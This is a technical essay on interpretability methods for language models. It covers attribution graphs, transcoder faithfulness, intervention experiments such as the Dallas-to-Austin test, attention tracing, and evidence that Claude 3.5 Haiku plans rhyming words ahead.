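The edges of an attribution graph are calculated, but its feature labels are interpretations. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for addition features by running every two-digit sum to see exactly when each feature was active, and found many mistakes. From example texts alone, they had concluded that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9. The wrong label describes an answer rather than a step towards it, so it would misplace the feature in any account of the calculation. Labels for vaguer subjects are presumably less accurate, and there is no full list of cases to check them against.

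Grouping features is hard to avoid, because they are often narrower than the concept a researcher cares about. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Researchers have to assemble a "say during" supernode by hand, from different features on different prompts. They also include features with several meanings if one of them fits. For example, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" supernode is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name.

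The simplified diagrams leave out parts that the researchers call "boring" but necessary, such as features that indicate the prompt is a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output these diagrams explain, and they leave readers to judge whether the groupings are sensible. A high completeness score for the pruned graph therefore doesn't apply to the diagram drawn from it.

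A feature can also matter because it is inactive. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features, but the graph would not show this because it includes only active features by default. To find such cases, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at the features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

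### Automating the annotation

Annotating one graph takes a researcher one to two hours. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically, by their output vectors or by their connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Later attempts differ mainly in the evidence they use to group features.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a method, first posted in November 2025, that labels and groups features by how they behave on related prompts. Given "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model picks out the main concepts and writes four or five similar sentences about them. The pipeline records where each feature is most active in each sentence, and fixed rules then assign the feature a role. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the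 sentences represents that word. A feature in layer 7 or above that peaks on words such as "is" and "the" gets a "say X" label, where X is the nearby content word it seems to promote. Other rules identify features for families of related words and for relationships. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

The extra sentences can correct a mistaken label. In the Dallas prompt, one feature is active on "is" and looks like a detector for that word. In the extra sentences, it peaks on "is", "the" or "as", always just before "capital", so the pipeline labels it "say capital".

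Birardi and Paulo ran this on Gemma-2-2B with a CLT. The pipeline grouped 458 of the Dallas graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-annotated version of the graph, with 21 features in five supernodes, scores 0.70 and 0.30. The pipeline's higher scores are unsurprising, since it uses about twenty times as many features. The human version's replacement score means that less than a third of the influence from the prompt to "Austin" runs through the features that a person chose to display.

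The pair also tested whether the groups had the effects their labels implied. They suppressed the features for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. With Texas as the second state, the model named Austin for 40 of the 49 other states when the Texas features were grouped automatically, and for 38 when they were grouped by a human. The groups for the other 49 states were automatic in both tests because nobody had annotated those graphs. Using random features from the same layers never worked. Using features chosen only for their high influence worked in at most 6 cases, so the grouping added something that the influence scores lacked.

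Across all pairs of states, the swap succeeded 72.8% of the time. It succeeded 77.8% of the time on questions about who wrote a book, 41.7% on who founded a company and 18.9% on a painter's first name. Neither control got above 7.6% on any of the four kinds of question. These are best-case figures, because for each pair Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups and, where the default strength failed, searched for one that worked. The controls also had a search over strengths, so the comparison is fair, but someone who fixed the settings in advance should expect fewer successes. Birardi and Paulo refined the rules on pilot graphs and did not measure how much the results depend on the exact thresholds. The rules also rely on a list of English function words and don't transfer cleanly to French.

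*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by their role in the computation. It calculates how much of a feature's activation comes from each prompt token and how much the feature contributes to each candidate output, then groups features with similar profiles on both measures. One language model describes each group, and another predicts the group's profile from the description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles. For eight groups on questions about state capitals, descriptions by people and by the language model scored about the same on inputs (0.78 and 0.77), but the model's descriptions scored higher on outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The researchers chose the number of groups by hand.

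Their reason for using profiles is relevant to planning. People usually label a feature from the text around its peak and the tokens it immediately promotes. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. Someone who looks only at a feature's immediate surroundings could easily mislabel it, or fail to label it, if it holds a word for use much later in the line.

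The simplest approach is to have a language model write the descriptions, as Patel and colleagues did. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges or drops groups. This costs 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 nodes and around 60 cents for one of about 585 nodes.

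The team compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the group's one member out of ten features. It succeeded 67% of the time with human groups and 81% with automatic groups of similar size, compared with 10% for guessing. That test may favour the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them from similar feature descriptions. In another test, the task was to identify which five of ten texts activated a feature in the group, and the score was 82% for both kinds of group. The pipeline also found a group for the unstated state or country in 97 of 100 two-step questions about the capitals of states and countries. Two of the three failures were oversights, and in the third the pruned graph had no such feature.

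When sorting is automated, people still judge what is interesting, but they do it by writing the instructions. Patel and colleagues tell GPT-5 mini to leave out nearly all features for grammar, punctuation and sentence structure, and they name "containment verb" as a group to dissolve. Birardi and Paulo's rules include a role for relationships and produce labels such as "(containing) related". So two pipelines can differ on whether they include "containing" in the explanation of the Dallas prompt. GPT-5 mini also sees the prompt and the model's top three predictions while it sorts, which could bias it towards the expected explanation, as it could a person. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known steps.

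Automation does offer a way to search for unexpected behaviour. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were, and read the top ten themselves. They judged two worth presenting. One was for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma-2-2B continues with "Fork". The snippet doesn't mention water, but features for rivers and streams were active, and when the researchers let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the model had planned ahead. But the model may simply associate "follow the North" with rivers, and the graph alone can't show which explanation is right.

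## Testing a graph by intervening on the model

The Dallas graph traces a path through transcoder features, which Claude 3.5 Haiku itself does not have. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat an attribution graph as a hypothesis about how the original model works. The error terms force the local replacement model's output to match the original model's, so the match is not evidence for that hypothesis.

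Even a replacement model that matched the original's outputs without error terms might compute them differently. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports that the replacement model of a network with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time on prompts from the paper's own memory tasks. It concludes that poor transcoders don't explain why one kind of circuit was missing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses the Texas example to object to such reasoning. If two mechanisms give the same output in every test, judging them by their outputs would make both seem faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the original. Interventions offer better evidence because, although the features still come from the transcoder, the researcher measures how changing them affects the original model's output.

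### Constrained patching

To intervene, a researcher keeps the prompt the same and changes the activation of one or more features. Multiplying an activation by M = 0 removes the feature, and M = −1 reverses it. Researchers can also inject a feature that was inactive on the prompt.

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, which makes it easy to count its effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the activity at layer 2 causes the activity at layer 3. Changing layer 2 would then already change layer 3, and a researcher who also changed layer 3 directly would double the effect. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

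1. Run the model normally and record its attention weights and the output of every MLP.
2. Choose an end layer. At each layer ℓ up to that point, replace the recorded MLP output y_ℓ with y_ℓ + (M − 1) · a · d_ℓ, where a is the feature's recorded activation and d_ℓ is its output vector for that layer.
3. Run the model again, keeping these MLP outputs and the recorded attention weights fixed. Above the end layer, the model's own MLPs compute as usual, but from altered input.

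This makes some confirmations trivial. Suppose feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. The edge from A to B has a weight of 3, and B is at the end layer. Multiplying A's activation by −1 then changes B's pre-activation by (−1 − 1) × 3 = −6. This change is guaranteed when attention and normalisation are fixed, because it reaches B through the same output vectors and linear routes that gave the edge its weight. The original MLPs' response to the change does not affect B. Ameisen and colleagues say that a researcher gets this effect "for free".

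The real test is whether C and the word also become weaker, because the model's own MLPs determine what happens after B. C and the word might not weaken, either because the path from B to C may not exist in the original model or because a mechanism missing from the graph may outweigh it. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's actual output the most important evidence, partly because constrained patching can't guarantee them.

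The choice of end layer also affects the result. An end layer that is too low leaves out much of what the feature writes, while one that is too high holds fixed the steps through which the feature acts. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features affect the answer mostly through "say _A" and similar features at layer 13 and above, so an intervention that extends well past layer 13 blocks most of its own effect. The researchers usually try a range of end layers and report the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an effect exists, but it makes the effect look larger than it would if they had chosen the layer in advance.

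Iterative patching recalculates the features inside the range after each change, so it includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks. Because it relies on the transcoder to calculate these effects, and errors build up as the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes, it is a weaker check on the transcoder.

### The Dallas experiment

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate a group of "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features then both promote "say Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step route.

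The team labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to make an intervention succeed. They then suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activations.

Suppressing Dallas weakened Texas and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unaffected, and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed Texas. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. So the model seems to work out which state the question is about separately from what kind of answer the question calls for.

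The model's switch to another state's capital is stronger evidence than the drop in Texas activation. Constrained patching may guarantee the drop, because the graph has a direct edge from Dallas to Texas, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will switch to another state's capital rather than to a random word or another fact about Dallas.

The California features that changed the answer to "Sacramento" came from the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". The graph for that prompt had the same shape, with California in place of Texas. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain the new answer, so the model must have some way of getting from a state to its capital that doesn't depend on the city in the prompt.

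Injecting California features strongly enough might produce "Sacramento" even if the model never normally used a state as an intermediate step. The suppression results are evidence against this explanation, because suppression weakens the model's own Texas features without adding another state. Birardi and Paulo's controls on Gemma-2-2B are also evidence against it, because swaps with random features from the same layers never worked there. The strength of the injection still matters, though. Lindsey and colleagues had to inject features for places other than US states more strongly, and they suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt.

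The experiment shows that Haiku can use a concept it never writes down as an intermediate step towards its answer. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the wording of the prompt almost names the two steps. Other cases below show that a step that seems just as natural to a person can be hard to find in the model.

### How well graphs predict the effects

Ameisen and colleagues ran similar tests on other prompts. The results mostly went in the expected direction, but their details were less reliable. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in "36+59=", Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. This looks as if the model had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers advise taking such explanations of exact answers "with a grain of salt".

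They also made three checks that were more systematic. In the first, they took a sample of 20 prompts, removed every feature in turn, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's influence in the graph predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation alone. This supports using influence to prune graphs.

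In the next check, the researchers took pairs of features, removed the earlier one, and recorded how much the later one's activation changed. The Spearman correlation between this change and the graph's influence score was 0.72, averaged over 20 prompts. Spearman correlation compares rankings, and is 1 if the two measures put all the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Graph influence is therefore a good guide to which connections matter, but it ignores whether an effect is positive or negative. The intervention also covered three layers, starting at the removed feature's own layer, so some of the agreement may come from direct effects that the method guarantees.

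In the hardest check, the team made the same change to the 18-layer model and its local replacement model at a single token position, then measured how closely the effects matched at each later layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.

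If the predicted and actual changes have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the error can't fall below 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever the size of the predicted change. The error of 0.4 one layer later is close to that minimum, so the replacement model got the size about right and most of the error came from the direction.

After that, the discrepancies compound. The direction of the effect gradually drifts, and its size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes go wrong because the local replacement model keeps its normalisation factors fixed, whereas the original model rescales its activations after a change. The largest transcoders did slightly worse than smaller ones on direction and considerably worse on size. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. Their error was lower after one layer, but it then grew slightly faster in the largest ones.

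The published interventions worked well even though the replacement model predicts distant effects poorly, partly because they test much less. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features, chose the layer with the largest effect, and checked whether other groups became more or less active. A graph makes far more detailed predictions, and the team says its circuit descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level". A two-step claim such as Texas to Austin is therefore safer than a long chain of precisely weighted steps.

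### Where a graph can mislead

Unexplained error is the easiest problem to see, because error nodes mark where a trace stops. A coherent diagram of the remaining features can hide these nodes, so a reader should check the full graph.

Frozen attention is harder to notice because the graph may look complete. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continued with "Sally". The graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. This edge is correct but explains little, because it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended had a similar path from the letter "B" in the list to "B" in the answer, but nothing in it showed how the model chose 1945 over the other years. A short path from a word in the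 prompt to the same word in the output is a sign that the graph may leave out important steps that determined where the model attended.

Another problem is that the interventions often had to be strong. Setting a feature to zero often didn't change the model's answer, so the team set features to negative multiples of their original values. When injecting a feature, they often used activations well above its usual range. They suspect this is necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism. A parallel route, such as the shortcut from Dallas, could also make it necessary by keeping the original answer in place. Either way, the intervention puts the model in a state it may never reach on ordinary text. A reader should check what strength was used, whether weaker settings had any effect, and whether unrelated features at the same strength had a similar effect. An effect that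 appears only at an extreme setting may not reflect what the model normally does.

The choice of examples limits any general conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues say they tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing which cases to study. That makes it less likely that they picked cases because the interventions worked, but they still picked cases with interesting graphs. Their success rate of about one prompt in four measures how often the method works, not how often Haiku reasons in two steps. A failed trace also doesn't show that the model lacked such a step, because the transcoder may have missed it.

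### Tracing attention

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to fill the gap left by frozen attention. Before softmax turns it into a weight, the score that an attention head gives a pair of positions is

score = x_q · W_QK · x_k

Here x_q is the residual stream at the position that reads, x_k is the stream at the position it might read from, and W_QK combines the head's two matrices for comparing them. If each stream is a sum of features, multiplying out the sums gives one term for every pair of features:

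a_i · b_j · (f_i · W_QK · g_j)

The reading position has feature f_i with activation a_i, and the other position has feature g_j with activation b_j. Other terms cover constants and whatever the features don't reconstruct. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs made the head attend where it did. The researchers call this QK attribution.

The team also needed to know which attention heads carried each edge of the graph. The number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and traced only from one layer to the next, so that no edge could pass through a chain of heads. Transcoders had been adopted to make the steps through MLPs linear. With this method those steps are no longer linear, so explanations of them may hold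 only for the particular prompt.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads responded to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features on "Sally" within those heads only, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted typical names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3 to 10% of all heads, because when one head stopped attending to "Sally", others in later layers began to compensate. When they froze the attention of the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. A part of a model may therefore matter in normal use even if suppressing it has little effect.

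For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to positions where "correct answer" features were active. To test this, the team suppressed those features on option B and added them to A or C. They couldn't tell how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs coming from other positions.

The most useful result for judging claims about intermediate steps came from asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow. The researchers expected it to retrieve the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. One set of attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another set did so when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check "18+5=23", again without clear signs that the model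 first worked out the sum. A person would probably say that both tasks involve an intermediate step, as the Dallas question does, but the experiments supported that description only for Dallas.

The method explains the scores of individual positions, but a head's attention also depends on how those scores compare with one another. Researchers still have to search through the negative terms by hand to see why a head did not attend to a position.

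### Replications in other models

Several groups have reimplemented the method. A 2025 report by Lindsey and colleagues, a collaboration between five organisations, describes two public libraries, circuit-tracer and EleutherAI's independently built Attribute. Goodfire made its own version for internal use. By the time of the report, users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

The replications produced graphs that generally made sense, though some pieces were missing and nobody could interpret some parts. Besides the two-step route in Gemma-2-2B, researchers found features in Llama-3.2 1B that track where clauses end. This is ambiguous in fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". Changing the features changed how the model continued the sentence. The method therefore works beyond Haiku and Anthropic's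 software, though Anthropic staff took part in the collaboration and most of the models were small.

Goodfire's study of GPT-2 compared its graph with earlier work on the same behaviour. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. The CLT produced useful features without special preparation. One of them is active when the starting year ends in a number close to 11, and it promotes larger numbers. But the features were narrower than the earlier work suggested, probably because sparse training favours narrow features. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

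Attribution graphs of addition may also be misleading. Other researchers have presented evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry, while attribution graphs show a table of separate features for different combinations of digits. Lindsey and colleagues think transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures into many pieces. A graph of a single prompt can also show how a model computes 57 + 39, but finding the general procedure for adding any two numbers would require comparing many prompts.

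### Do transcoders invent or skip steps?

The most serious criticism is that a transcoder can copy a layer's outputs accurately while using a mechanism of its own. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, gives a simple example. The original model computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. On varied data, a transcoder learned these two parts for each number. Olah then made one particular list, with ones in its first three places and zeros elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a special feature for that list, although the original model treated it like any other. Using one feature for the whole list was sparser than using three.

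A researcher who took such a feature to be part of the model would conclude that the model had memorised something. The same could happen with a common fact in a language model, so a shortcut in a graph needs to be tested with its own intervention before anyone treats it as real.

Olah also says the problem may have limits, because a transcoder has to match the original model after every layer, with only one nonlinear step each time. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same data in memory after every step would probably be the same program.

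The toy model in the LessWrong post *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that this protection can fail for a CLT. The model takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, and computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second layer combines them. According to the post, the trained CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible input combinations but had no active features at the second layer. It used eight features at the first layer as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly from them. A per-layer transcoder did find the second step.

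The post also reports signs of this in real models. In GPT-2, the CLT often had more than three times as many active features at the lowest layer as at later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the output in CLT graphs came from the two lowest layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders the contributions built up steadily with depth.

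The post's main case study is the MIT License, a standard software licence that Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph included features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. These were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT graph had no counterpart to these features and looked like pure memorisation. The researchers concede that they can't be certain which graph is right without knowing the true mechanism. Still, the interventions show that the verb features affect the original model, so they are unlikely to be mere artefacts of the transcoder.

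One reader of the post cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for a demonstration in the toy model. A researcher on the project agreed that this would be a useful test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement, since two different methods of multiplication can agree on every input. Another reader suggested that the licence case showed only that the CLT had missed a feature. The reply was that the training penalty encourages CLTs to miss features in the middle layers.

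That explanation is less certain than the toy result. The penalty uses the combined length of a feature's output vectors, so writing equally to N layers increases it only by a factor of √N. The post proposes adding the vectors' individual lengths instead, which would increase the total by a factor of N. One commenter had tried something like this with CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. This informal report suggests that the combined length isn't the whole cause.

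Shabalin and Piotrowski tested per-layer transcoders by comparing each transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. A Jacobian is a matrix of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The features that closely copy single neurons reached this score by themselves, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Other layers gave similar results. So most of the transcoder's features may help rebuild the MLP's output without reflecting how the MLP responds to change.

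This is important evidence from inside the field, as Piotrowski works at Anthropic and Shabalin was in its fellowship programme. But it concerns very small changes, and the two researchers list as a limitation that they did not test interventions. Olah also expects even a good transcoder to match the original model imperfectly. If the original model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, its Jacobian will include effects unrelated to the concept in use.

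Olah suggests penalising differences between the two Jacobians during training. In the absolute-value example, this removed the false memorisation feature but left some others slightly distorted. To test a disputed step in an existing graph, the LessWrong post recommends blocking the signal from one layer to the next. If the behaviour survives, the two layers may only be reinforcing the same feature, but if it fails, the later layer needed the earlier result. This was easy in the toy model, where every value had a separate direction. In a language model, many features share nearly the same space, so blocking "Texas" on its way to "Austin" may also disturb other information the model needs.

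## Testing for a planned word: rhyming couplets in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the Dallas question, Haiku needed its representation of Texas only to produce the next word. If it chooses "rabbit" before starting a line of verse, its representation of "rabbit" has to affect what it writes several words later.

### Forward and backward planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen turn this into two conditions. Suppose a model has read n tokens. It engages in latent planning, meaning planning that it doesn't write out, if it has an internal representation of some token or concept t that meets both of these:

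- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output t at a later position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
- **Backward planning:** the representation causes the model to output a context that licenses t, meaning words that t can properly follow.

The requirement that k be greater than 1 rules out the very next token, which a model has to represent anyway.

Choosing a single word to fit a later one can be enough for backward planning. For example, a model completing a sentence about someone who handles financial records might write "an" rather than "a" because it already represents "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because "is"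 would come next whatever the capital was.

Both conditions are about causes, so predicting a future word from the model's activations isn't enough to meet them. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the model only has to add 2 each time.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, define the two terms slightly differently, in ways that matter for couplets. They allow the early representation to encode just a property of the later word, such as its rhyme, so "something that rhymes with 'grab it'" may count as a plan, though it is much looser than "rabbit". They also count backward planning as successful only if the words in between make the planned word more likely.

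### Earlier attempts to read future words

Researchers were already decoding future tokens before anyone traced a couplet. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a single vector inside GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, reveals about later tokens. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model should continue with "New York City". The researchers copied the vector at "in" from one layer and put it into the same layer of a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about". They then checked whether the second run produced "New York City".

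The best version replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to bring out the later tokens. It recovered the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for guesses based on which tokens often occur side by side. It worked best on vectors from the middle layers, whereas the immediate next token was easiest to read at the last layer.

This is good evidence that the information is present, but weak evidence of planning, and Pal and colleagues didn't call it that. When they decoded "York", they had already supplied "New", and the original model might work out "York" afresh once "New" is in the text. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence, from 26% for the least confident group of predictions to 95% for the most confident. Much of what they decoded may therefore have been text that was easy to predict anyway, like the even numbers. They looked no more than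 four tokens ahead and tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

A model might also hold information about later tokens without having computed it for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for such information. With pre-caching, the model computes features because they will help predict a later token, even though they don't help predict the next one. With breadcrumbs, the features that most help predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones.

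Wu and colleagues separated the two by changing how models learn. Ordinary training adjusts what a model computes at earlier positions to reduce errors at later ones, which encourages pre-caching. Their method, myopic training, blocks those adjustments. A myopic model can still read its earlier vectors, but it isn't trained to store anything in them for later use. The further its performance falls below an ordinary model's, the more pre-caching matters.

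On an artificial task, the myopic models did much worse than ordinary ones. The models received a series of numbers and sometimes had to output a sum of sines of the previous ten. Ordinary two-layer transformers computed each sine as the number arrived, before it was needed, and had losses between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic models had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero would give a loss of 1.26.

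On English text, the difference was small. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that couldn't use earlier positions at all scored 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier text remained without pre-caching. The researchers concluded that breadcrumbs explain small language models better, but that pre-caching becomes more important with size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. Their measure averages over all tokens in short passages, so a model could plan its rhymes and barely affect the result.

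Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add another explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns a feature because it is useful at one position, it may also compute that feature at positions where it has no use, even under myopic training. An early "rabbit" feature could therefore exist even if training never favoured it as preparation for a later word.

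The task also seems to affect how far ahead a model's activations carry information about later tokens. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses a model's activations into a short code and measures how much the code reveals about each later token. In models trained on sequences from a formal grammar, the code was informative mainly about the next few tokens. In models trained to find paths, it remained fairly informative about tokens further ahead. These results are still correlations and don't test whether the models used the information.

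In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the vectors from which a model produces the first token of its response, to predict properties of the whole response, such as its length. If the predictions were better than trivial, they concluded that the model exhibits "response planning".

Hanna and Ameisen tested that conclusion with one of the same tasks, in which a model continues a children's story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. For Llama 3 8B, probes on the end of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect). Hanna and Ameisen then paired prompts that led to different animals and replaced all the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. If the probes had found a plan, the animal should have changed to the other prompt's animal. It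 did so less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and it usually stayed the same.

The swap left earlier tokens untouched, so it could have missed a plan stored there or spread over several positions. It was also more effective in Llama 3 8B, the only model in the test that Dong and colleagues had used. But the stories gave little sign of backward planning either. One introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

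### Two candidate words on the line break

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and this first line:

> He saw a carrot and had to grab it,

Choosing its most likely token at each step, Haiku continued:

> His hunger was like a starving rabbit

Claude 3.5 Haiku could have improvised this line, as the researchers expected, by writing something sensible and finding a rhyme only when the last word was due. At that final step, features for the rhyme and features for the meaning would each make some words more likely, and the model would produce "rabbit" because both sets raised its probability.

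When they traced the graph back from "rabbit", however, they found important parts on the newline token, which marks the break between the two lines. Features active on "it" activated features for rhyming with sounds such as "it" and "et", which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidates then promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. The full graph also included features for parts of the candidate words, such as the "ab" sound that "rabbit" and "habit" share with "grab".

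The "rabbit" features were therefore active seven words before "rabbit" appeared, when the model was about to write "His". This goes further than the decoding studies because the graph also gives a route from the early features to the later word. But the route is a hypothesis taken from the replacement model, so the experiment had not yet met either condition.

### Changing the last word from the newline

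To test the route, the researchers suppressed the features for the candidate words and the rhyme on the newline token, and injected features for other words and rhymes there. They then measured the probability of the line's last word. The changes strongly affected the last word.

At this stage the researchers had not yet let Haiku rewrite the line, so the words between the newline and the last position stayed the same. The change at the newline could therefore affect the last position only through the model's internal activations. This meets the condition for forward planning, at least for this couplet.

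The researchers then repeated the intervention at one token after another, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and boosting the "green" feature. They had found the "green" feature in a different poem, where it played the same planning role. Steering had an effect only at the newline.

This shows that the features don't force a word into the output regardless of where a researcher injects them. A push towards "green" in the middle of the second line had no effect, even though it was closer to the last word. The result also indicates that the model forms its plan before it writes the first word of the line.

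The features aren't specific to planning. The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, including misspellings, and Hanna and Ameisen observe that planning features appear simply to represent the word. A feature's label alone therefore isn't enough to identify a plan. The evidence for planning is that the feature is active before the word is due and affects what the model writes later.

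### Writing towards the word

To see whether Haiku also worked backward from the planned word, Lindsey and colleagues computed another graph for "like", the fourth word of the line. The same "rabbit" features on the newline promoted a group of features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the second line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", according to Maar and colleagues. The words before "habit" also changed to suit it. The line no longer needed "like", since hunger can literally be a habit but not a rabbit. The text before the second line was identical in both cases. This is the experiment's most direct evidence of backward planning, because a representation of the last word affected the choice of an earlier one.

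Next, the researchers repeated their interventions at the newline and let Haiku write the whole second line. They drew 500 samples per experiment to estimate how likely each final word was. Haiku restructured the line so that it ended in a word that matched the intervention.

The researchers also injected either "rabbit" or "green" into each of 25 randomly sampled poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and without an injection Haiku ended the second line with "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme.

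The random sample makes the result much stronger evidence that Haiku can carry a word forward, since the researchers didn't choose poems where the method was likely to work. The result is less informative about backward planning, because the 70% figure measures only how the lines end, and a line could end in "green" without leading up to it well.

The published examples are mixed in this respect. After a first line about boxes of books, the "rabbit" version describes stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit", which clearly prepares for the animal. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the "green" version is "who tried to be helpful and green", which could have ended in almost any adjective. Three of the four published "green" lines end with an adjective followed by "and green", and three of the four "rabbit" lines end in a comparison with "like a". These constructions can fit an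 adjective or an animal into a line on any subject, so Haiku might need to know only what kind of word is coming to write them.

One example the researchers present as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". Either they accepted near-synonyms or the feature sometimes represents the animal rather than the exact word. Hanna and Ameisen's definition allows for this because it covers planned concepts as well as planned tokens, but the example makes the phrase "planned word" a little too precise.

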